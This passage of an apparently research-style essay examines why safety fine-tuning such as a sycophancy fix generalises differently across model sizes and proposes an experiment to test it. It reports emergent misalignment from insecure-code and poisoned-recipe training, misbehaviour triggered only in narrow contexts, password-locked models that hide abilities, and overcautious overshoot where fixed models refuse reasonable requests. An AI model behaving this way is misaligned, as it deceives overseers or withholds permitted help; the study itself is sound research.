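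Other comparisons of model size disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. They also cite a comparison of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reported no clear relationship with size across its models. Two of the newest, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, hardly changed, though the adapter may simply have had little effect on the smaller one.

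Some of this disagreement may come from comparing models that had learned their training data to different degrees. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that broad misbehaviour usually increased as loss on the narrow data fell. It also tested several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, looking for one that would let the model learn risky financial advice equally well with less harm elsewhere. None gave a meaningful improvement. In tests with at least 200 questions, the best schedule's advantage at an equal or lower loss was only about two to four points out of 100. Comparing model sizes without accounting for loss is therefore likely to mislead.

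The same team looked for traces of the pre-trained model in the fine-tuned model's behavior. The fine-tuned model tended to score badly on the same questions as the pre-trained model, with a correlation of about 0.3. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in later scores. So how far a lesson spreads depends partly on the model's state before fine-tuning, as the idea of prior odds requires. But these models were all about the same size, so the result doesn't show that stronger models start with better priors.

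### A broad lesson with a narrow trigger

A rule can cover a broad range of behavior but apply only in narrow contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

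The bad behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but only in conversations about the sea. The model had learned this limit from the harmless recipes. A strong model can therefore learn quite a specific condition if the data contain one, so it doesn't always adopt the broadest rule.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the questions came with an instruction to format the answer like code. A sycophancy fix mixed with ordinary training data could have the same problem. If all the disagreement is in one style of dialogue and all the ordinary chat is in another, the model may learn to disagree only in the first style.

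By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it covered more domains. This matches what the Bayesian illustration predicts for varied examples, except that the behaviour here is harmful rather than safe.

### Whether safe behaviour spreads as far as harmful behaviour

That substitution may not be justified. There are at least two reasons why harmful lessons might spread further than safe ones.

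One possible explanation is that harmful examples are more surprising. A well-meaning assistant would almost never hide a security flaw in someone's code, so a few such examples are strong evidence of a different kind of assistant. A polite correction is much less informative, since a generally honest assistant and one with a narrow habit would both write it. The harmful example therefore has a large Bayes factor, while the polite correction has one close to 1.

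Harmful training may also do part of its damage by erasing earlier safety training, which would affect many situations without the model inferring any rule. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, although the most downvoted answers caused more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, but initial alignment did not predict the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code. They suggest that better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A safety fix can't spread by erasing good behaviour, so it may affect fewer situations than harmful training does.

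One result from training on good behaviour supports this objection. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair two strong models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that had been trained on insecure code, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data, so the good behaviour they learned from chat had not fully carried over to prompts in that style.

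OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares the two directions more evenly. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI chooses the right action, and another copy on 230,000 in which the AI chooses the wrong one. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

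On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the copy trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were a little less similar to the documents. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples did not differ consistently, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

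Here the harmful lesson had less effect as the test situations became less like the training data, just as the safe one did, which counts against a general asymmetry between them. However, training on stories about other AIs differs from training on dialogues that show the assistant what to do, and the later reasoning training may have weakened both lessons. OpenAI tested only one model size, so it is unknown whether a larger model would have generalized either lesson more broadly.

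The best evidence that size helps safe behaviour to spread is still Howe and colleagues' finding that defences transfer in classifiers. A direct test on chat models would train them on two versions of the same 300 questions, one in which the assistant corrects the user and one in which it gives in. Starting with models that fail about half the time would give both versions equal room to change them. If larger models extend the bad habit further than small ones do, but not the good habit, emergent misalignment is a poor guide to safety fixes.

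### Equal loss and increasing distance

A developer can test the abstraction explanation by stopping every model at the same in-style loss, then comparing absorption on items that are less and less like the training examples. All the models train on the same 300 dialogues, and the stronger ones stop early, so the weak model doesn't benefit from extra dialogues.

The developer saves a checkpoint of each model every few steps and measures its loss on held-out in-style items, counting only the words that express agreement or disagreement. The developer then chooses a target loss that every model reaches, such as the weakest model's lowest loss, and selects each model's first checkpoint to reach it. The developer also confirms that in-style absorption is about equal across these checkpoints. The test items should use facts that all the models know.

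The invented results below show two ways the comparison could turn out. The figures are absorption.

| Test item | Strong model | Weak model, narrower rule | Weak model, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident user gets a new fact wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A hesitant user gets a fact wrong | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| A programmer thinks a faulty function works | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| A user wants a summary of a report that contains a false claim | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
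| A long task depends on the user's false assumption | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If the weak model has learned a narrower rule than the strong one, the two will perform about equally on items similar to the training dialogues, but the weak model will fall behind as the items become less familiar. The gap will close again on the least familiar items, where the fine-tuning no longer helps either model. If both models have learned the same rule, they will perform similarly however familiar the items are. In that case, the original gap came from how quickly or how fully the models had learned the dialogues, and abstraction isn't needed to explain it.

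Stopping early may mean the strong model has seen fewer of the dialogues, so the result is more convincing if it still does better on distant items. But early stopping can also hide a real difference. In the insecure-code experiments, the broad effect mostly appeared after the models had nearly mastered the task, so a comparison then would have missed most of it. The developer should therefore keep training after the chosen checkpoint and plot absorption on distant items against in-style loss for the whole run. If the strong model does better only late in the run, the weak model needs equally long training after its own loss levels off before the two can be compared.

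The order of the items also needs some justification. People can rank them by how closely they resemble the dialogues. Zhang and colleagues offer a measure that doesn't depend on human judgement. They record the model's internal activity at the last token of each prompt, before any fine-tuning, and find the main directions in which it varies across the training prompts. For a test prompt with activity a,

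overlap = ‖P(a − μ)‖ / ‖a − μ‖

where μ is the average activity on the training prompts and P keeps only the part that lies along those main directions. An overlap of 1 means that the test prompt varies only in ways that the training prompts do, and 0 means that it has nothing in common with them. In a middle layer of the 32-billion-parameter models, overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely a test prompt's shift under fine-tuning resembled the shifts of the training prompts. Overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the last layer the first figure fell to 26%, so the choice of layer matters.

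To compare models of different sizes, the developer should calculate the overlap with a single model and use that ranking for all the others. A strong model may well represent the Sydney dialogue and the faulty function as more alike than a weak model does, and that would be the abstraction the test is meant to detect. If overlap were measured separately with each model, this difference would disappear from the graph. The separate measurements are useful afterwards, because if the strong model shows more overlap on the items where it does better, that would help explain why the fix extended to them.

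### When the rule is too broad

The developer wants the model to learn a broad rule, but an even broader one also fits the training dialogues. If the user is wrong in all 300 dialogues, the assistant's replies fit the rule "contradict users" equally well. A model that readily infers broad rules could learn that rule instead and then score very well on neighbouring-style items for the wrong reason.

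In the original example, the large model gave in on 18% of the neighbouring-style items and the small one on 54%. Suppose the developer now adds matching items on which the user is right:

| Model | Contradicts a user who is wrong | Contradicts a user who is right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 82% | 30% | 1.44 |
| Small | 46% | 5% | 1.54 |

The small model is slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, as measured by discrimination in signal detection theory. The large model only contradicts people more often. It has learned a cruder rule, even though its absorption of 0.70, against 0.10 for the small model, would look like strong evidence of a better one.

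The harmless items must therefore cover the same range of distances as the other items. A large model might agree with a correct user in a conversation that resembles the dialogues, but still argue with a programmer whose function works. Overshoot can also affect behaviour that isn't about facts. The model might dispute someone's taste in music, or refuse an unusual but reasonable instruction, because it has learned to resist users in general. A model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests would overshoot by refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

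The obvious remedy is to add examples in which the user is right, like some of those in Wei and colleagues' data, and even a few can have a large effect. If agreeing with a correct user is 96% likely under "do not defer to false claims" and 2% likely under "contradict users", one such example favours the better rule by a factor of 48. That is nearly as much as three of the new forms in the earlier illustration.

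Where the developer puts these examples also matters, as the poisoned recipes show. If the users who are wrong all talk about geography and the users who are right all talk about code, a strong model could learn to contradict people about geography and agree with them about code. It would pass every in-style item of both kinds but still agree with the programmer whose function is faulty. Each form and subject in the fix therefore needs some users who are right and some who are wrong, so that only the truth of the user's claim predicts the assistant's reply.

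## Separating the explanations in one experiment

A small team can test all four explanations together by giving the same fix to models that vary independently in size and length of pre-training. The team then equalizes what the models know and how well they have learned the dialogues, and measures how much of the gap remains.

### Choosing a model ladder

The team needs base checkpoints from several sizes of model, and it needs to know what text they trained on. Four open ladders come close, each with a drawback:

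- K2-Horizon, which its developers describe in *K2-Horizon* (2026), includes three ordinary models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters that trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The data and dozens of checkpoints per model are public. However, the data include instruction-following examples and a great deal of synthetic text, so the base models may already have seen assistants correcting users. The 0.9-billion-parameter model trained on less text with a different schedule, so it doesn't belong on the ladder.
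- Pythia has 154 public checkpoints for each model and one data order for all sizes, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes. Its models are weak by current standards. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out those with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.
- OLMo 2 comes in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints of each after successive stages of post-training. But the amount of pre-training varies with size. Ai2's *OLMo 2*, the developer's overview, gives up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B one. The newer Olmo 3 has only two sizes.
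- Delphi, from an open project called Marin, covers many combinations of size and training length, and lowers the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of its models, warns that accuracy stays near chance in runs that used less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That rules out most of the suite, because a model that guesses can't pass a knowledge check.

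Some other suites give every model the same number of training tokens per parameter. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses such suites to predict whole training curves, but they don't suit this study because a model twice as large also trains on twice as much text.

K2-Horizon is the best choice for the main study. The team should search its public training data for dialogues that resemble the fix. Pythia is useful for a trial run that takes less compute. It can also help estimate how much chance in pre-training affects the results, since K2-Horizon has only one run per size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia that differ only in their random seed. Giving all ten the same fix would show how much absorption varies between them.

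### Varying size and length of pre-training

The team takes checkpoints of the three K2-Horizon models after about 2, 7 and 22 trillion tokens, which gives nine models covering every combination of size and training length. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) used a similar grid of three Pythia sizes and three training lengths, and first verified that each download contained the right weights. The same check is worth doing here, because one mislabelled checkpoint could spoil the comparison.

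Each of the nine models also gets a capability score. Suppose the 7B model after 22 trillion tokens scores the same as the 32B model after 2 trillion. If the two absorb the fix equally well, capability probably explains how well a model absorbs it. If the 32B model absorbs more, size has an effect that the score doesn't capture. Early checkpoints may be near chance on harder benchmarks, so the score should use the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Marin found that this probability improves smoothly even while accuracy does not.

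K2-Horizon's 36B-A4B model allows another comparison of this kind. It uses only about 4.7 billion parameters per token, yet matches or comes within a few points of the 32B model on every benchmark. If it also absorbs as much of the fix, the number of active parameters matters less than capability. Its design differs in other ways, so the result would only be supporting evidence.

Longer pre-training doesn't always make a model easier to fix. Springer and colleagues found that the decline in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter, but they saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model on the ladder finishes with about 5,800 tokens per parameter and the largest with about 680, so overtraining the small model could explain a gap between the finished models. If so, the small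 model should absorb more of the fix after 7 trillion tokens than after 22 trillion.

Another problem with the public OLMo checkpoints was that the learning rate fell during pre-training, so training length and learning rate changed together. K2-Horizon's developers kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, which avoids this, but none of the nine checkpoints has had the usual final reduction. To see whether that makes a difference, the team could give the 3.7B and 7B checkpoints the same short phase with a falling rate and repeat one dose.

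### The failure and two versions of the fix

Factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct and checkable answer under social pressure, is a good failure to study because the team can test separately whether the model answers correctly without that pressure. The effect of training on it also seems to depend on model size. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning can make small models less robust but usually makes large ones more robust. The models did not all receive the same training, so this doesn't establish a difference in absorption, but it is a reason to look for one. The test items could also use the 13 kinds of pressure from that study.

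Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the team first trains all nine on the same 2,000 ordinary instructions. It takes these from a public collection such as Tülu 3 and removes any in which an assistant corrects a user. The team then measures absorption relative to the failure rate after this step.

The fix comes in two versions of 3,000 dialogues each. Both use the same facts and cover the same 15 subjects, and in both the user is right half of the time. In the single-template version, every user asserts a claim confidently in the same sentence pattern. The varied version uses 20 forms, such as a hesitant question or a request to check some code, with ten dialogues for each combination of form and subject. The team keeps several more forms out of both versions for the neighbouring-style items, because a form missing from one version may appear in the other.

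The doses are 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 dialogues, with each set containing the smaller ones. Nine models, two versions, five doses and five seeds make 450 runs. If each run makes two passes through its data, together they process about 800,000 dialogues, as many examples as 160 runs in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep. The main part of that sweep alone had 1,008 planned runs, so the workload is realistic for a small team.

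### Settings for each model

The team tunes the learning rate separately for each of the nine checkpoints, rather than once per model size, because Springer and colleagues found that high rates do more damage after longer pre-training. Four rates from 0.0001 to 0.003 are a reasonable start. The best rate may also change with the dose. O'Neill and colleagues found that it rose by a factor of about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in training tokens, though they tested a narrower range than the doses here cover. The team should therefore tune at 300 dialogues and check the choice at 30 and 3,000.

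Batch size can stay the same throughout. In one example from *Learning Rate Matters*, tuning only the batch size gave at most 16.1% accuracy, while tuning the learning rate at a fixed batch size gave about 20.6%. An adapter of rank 64 should be large enough, since O'Neill and colleagues found little benefit from higher ranks.

A separate set of runs measures how many parameters the team has to train for each model to reach the same in-style failure rate, such as 15%. Adapters are poorly suited to this because even the smallest has thousands of parameters, and more in a larger model. The random projection that Aghajanyan and colleagues used works better because it allows exactly 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trainable parameters in a model of any size. These runs use all 3,000 dialogues and continue until absorption levels off, so that a shortage of examples or training isn't mistaken for a shortage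 of parameters.

If the team uses adapters of different ranks instead, it may need a different learning rate for each rank. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the best rate in one common set-up is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so the best rate at rank 64 would be one-eighth of that at rank 1. In other set-ups, the best rate hardly depends on rank.

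### What each explanation predicts

The first three rows below cover the knowledge-matched test, the dose curve and the equal-loss test, in that order. These rows concern the gap in absorption on neighbouring-style items after the single-template fix. The last row concerns in-style items with shared facts.

| Comparison | Latent knowledge | Superficial alignment | Sample efficiency | Abstraction |
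|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-matched items, 300 dialogues each | Gap closes | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| All items, large dose for the small model | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Knowledge-matched items at equal in-style loss | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Trained parameters needed | About equal | Fewer in the large model | About equal | No clear prediction |

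If the gap closes on knowledge-matched items, that suggests latent knowledge explains it, while a gap that remains on those items at equal in-style loss suggests abstraction. Superficial alignment and sample efficiency differ only in the last row, because a small model that needs a bigger change may still make that change with enough dialogues. The table also assumes that the dialogues don't teach the missing facts. If they do, enough of them could close a gap caused by missing knowledge.

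Each prediction assumes that only one explanation applies. In practice, a gap will probably shrink in several rows without closing in any, and the team will then have to decide how much each cause contributed.

### Removing the gap in stages

The invented figures below show absorption on neighbouring-style items for the 3.7B and 32B models. Both models had 22 trillion tokens of pre-training and the single-template fix. To reach equal in-style loss, the small model trained on 3,000 dialogues and the large one on 300.

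| Condition | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dialogues each, all facts | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 300 dialogues each, shared facts only | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Equal in-style loss, all facts | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Equal in-style loss, shared facts only | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The gap shrinks when the models have the same facts, so latent knowledge explains some of it. It also shrinks when the small model gets more dialogues, which points to sample efficiency or superficial alignment. If both models need about 1,000 trained numbers to reach the same in-style failure rate, sample efficiency is the better explanation for the part of the gap that more dialogues close.

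A gap of 0.20 remains with both controls in place. That fits abstraction, but the gap would also include the effects of anything else the team failed to control. If the varied fix reduces the remaining gap to 0.05, the small model could apply the broader rule after all and needed more varied examples to learn it.

It is tempting to say what share of the original gap each cause explains, but the answer depends on the order of the controls:

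| Order | Credit to knowledge | Credit to extra dialogues | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match knowledge first | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Add dialogues first | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Extra dialogues look more important than knowledge in the first order, but knowledge looks more than twice as important as extra dialogues in the second. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two controls strengthen each other, and each calculation attributes the extra gain from combining them to whichever control is added second. Extra dialogues raise the small model's absorption by 0.22 when it knows the facts, but by only 0.12 when it may not know them.

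Financial forecasters have the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that changing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference, but the amount credited to each input can depend heavily on the order of the changes. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each input's credit over all possible orders. Here it gives 0.23 to knowledge and 0.17 to extra dialogues.

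Averaging the two orders can hide a serious disagreement between them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) examines a related way of dividing differences between groups, and shows that a factor can appear to widen a gap from one starting point and narrow it from another. If matching knowledge narrowed the gap by 0.20 in one order and widened it by 0.10 in the other, the average, a narrowing of 0.05, would describe neither. The team should therefore publish the gap in every condition. Two controls require four conditions, and three would require eight.

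These comparisons need far more test items than a simple before-and-after test. With 200 items per condition and a starting failure rate of 60%, the 95% interval around a change in the gap is roughly ±0.25, wider than all but the largest credit in the table. With 2,000 items it is about ±0.08, before allowing for judge errors and differences between seeds.

### Planting a known latent behaviour

If the tests find no latent knowledge or skill, there may have been none, or the tests may have missed it. A positive control, in which the team deliberately hides a behaviour in a model, can help distinguish these cases.

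Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested ways to bring out the ability without the password. Prompting was enough in multiple-choice tests. They also made a version that hid the ability more thoroughly, and only fine-tuning brought out that version's ability to write code. They conclude that fine-tuning is the most trustworthy method where it is possible.

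For the sycophancy study, the team could teach one copy of the 7B model to correct mistaken users in many different forms, then train it to do so only when the prompt contains a password and to give in otherwise. A second copy would get the same amount of training with the same password, but would learn to give in every time. Without the password, both copies look equally sycophantic, although only the first has learned to correct users.

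The team then gives both copies the ordinary fix. The copy with the hidden behaviour should need fewer dialogues and fewer trained parameters. If the tests don't distinguish the two copies, they are unlikely to detect latent behaviour that arose naturally. The other copy may still have picked up some ability to correct users in pre-training, so the relevant measure is the difference between the copies.

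The same method can check the equal-loss test. The team could hide a broad rule in one copy and a narrow rule in another, such as correcting only users who sound certain. At equal in-style loss, the copy with the broad rule should do better on neighbouring-style items. If it doesn't, the test can't detect abstraction even when the team knows it is there.

Hidden behaviours are probably easier to recover than natural ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough, even from a restricted subject, but acknowledged that its models differ from natural cases. In a comment on the essay *Narrow finetuning is different*, one of the paper's researchers guessed that the paper understated the number of examples needed by a factor of 2 to 10. By that estimate, a behaviour that takes 30 dialogues to recover from the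 planted model could take 60 to 300 in a natural case. The control is therefore useful for checking that the tests work, but much less useful for deciding how few dialogues count as evidence of latent behaviour.

### Narrow fine-tuning and ordinary post-training

Developers rarely train a model on only 300 similar dialogues, and in ordinary post-training they mix such examples with many others. *Narrow finetuning is different* gives several reasons why results may not carry over between the two. Training on narrow data doesn't penalise odd behaviour on other subjects. It can also make the training topic influence replies where it is irrelevant, and what the model learns may be fragile.

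The second of these effects is measurable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity on only the first few tokens of unrelated web text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could ask each model 50 questions. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

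A sycophancy fix could similarly make a model more likely to correct people in all sorts of conversations. Absorption on neighbouring-style items would then be higher than after ordinary post-training, and the model might also contradict users who are right. If this effect is stronger in larger models, part of the gap between sizes would be a side effect of the narrow data.

Minder and colleagues removed most of the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated document for every ten training documents clearly reduced it. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the same mixture also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Mixing can therefore reduce both how much a model learns and the side effects, possibly by different amounts in models of different sizes.

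The study therefore needs a mixed-data condition. The team can mix the 300 dialogues with 2,700 ordinary instructions, which makes the fix 10% of the data. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that a similar share worked well for examples about values added to the Tülu 3 collection, although the best share for a sycophancy fix may be different. For comparison, the team trains another copy of each model on the same 3,000 examples, but with all the ordinary instructions first and the 300 dialogues last, so that only the mixing differs.

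The team should then train both copies on 1,000 unrelated instructions and measure absorption again, because the copies may differ in how well they retain the fix. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that moving some music data from post-training into pre-training, with the total held constant, made a model worse at music immediately after post-training but helped it retain more after further fine-tuning on chemistry. Mixing a fix with ordinary instructions happens later and on a much smaller scale, but it could likewise look worse at first and last longer.

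The mixed condition matters most to a developer who plans to include the fix in the next round of post-training. The main results apply more directly to someone who adds the fix to a finished model, for instance through a company's fine-tuning service, because that is narrow fine-tuning. If the gap appears only with narrow data, it doesn't explain why stronger models come out of ordinary post-training safer.

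### Outcomes that would leave the question undecided

Some results would not support any of the explanations over the others, however carefully the team ran the study:

- The original gap is no larger than the variation between seeds, so there may be nothing to explain.
- The weakest checkpoint knows so few of the facts that hardly any items remain after matching, or the remaining items are so easy that every model passes them.
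- The small model is still improving at 3,000 dialogues, so it might yet catch up or level off.
- The small model never reaches the large model's in-style loss, and stopping the large model early enough to match it leaves almost no absorption in either model to compare.
- Neighbouring-style absorption is close to 0 or close to 1 in every model.
- The tests fail to detect the planted behaviour.
- Size and length of pre-training have opposite effects, and overtraining of the small model is a plausible reason.
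- The two orders of control rank the causes differently, as in the invented example. The team can then say that both matter, but not which matters more.
- The gap closes with the varied fix, but also with an equal number of extra single-template dialogues. Variety and quantity would then be equally good explanations.
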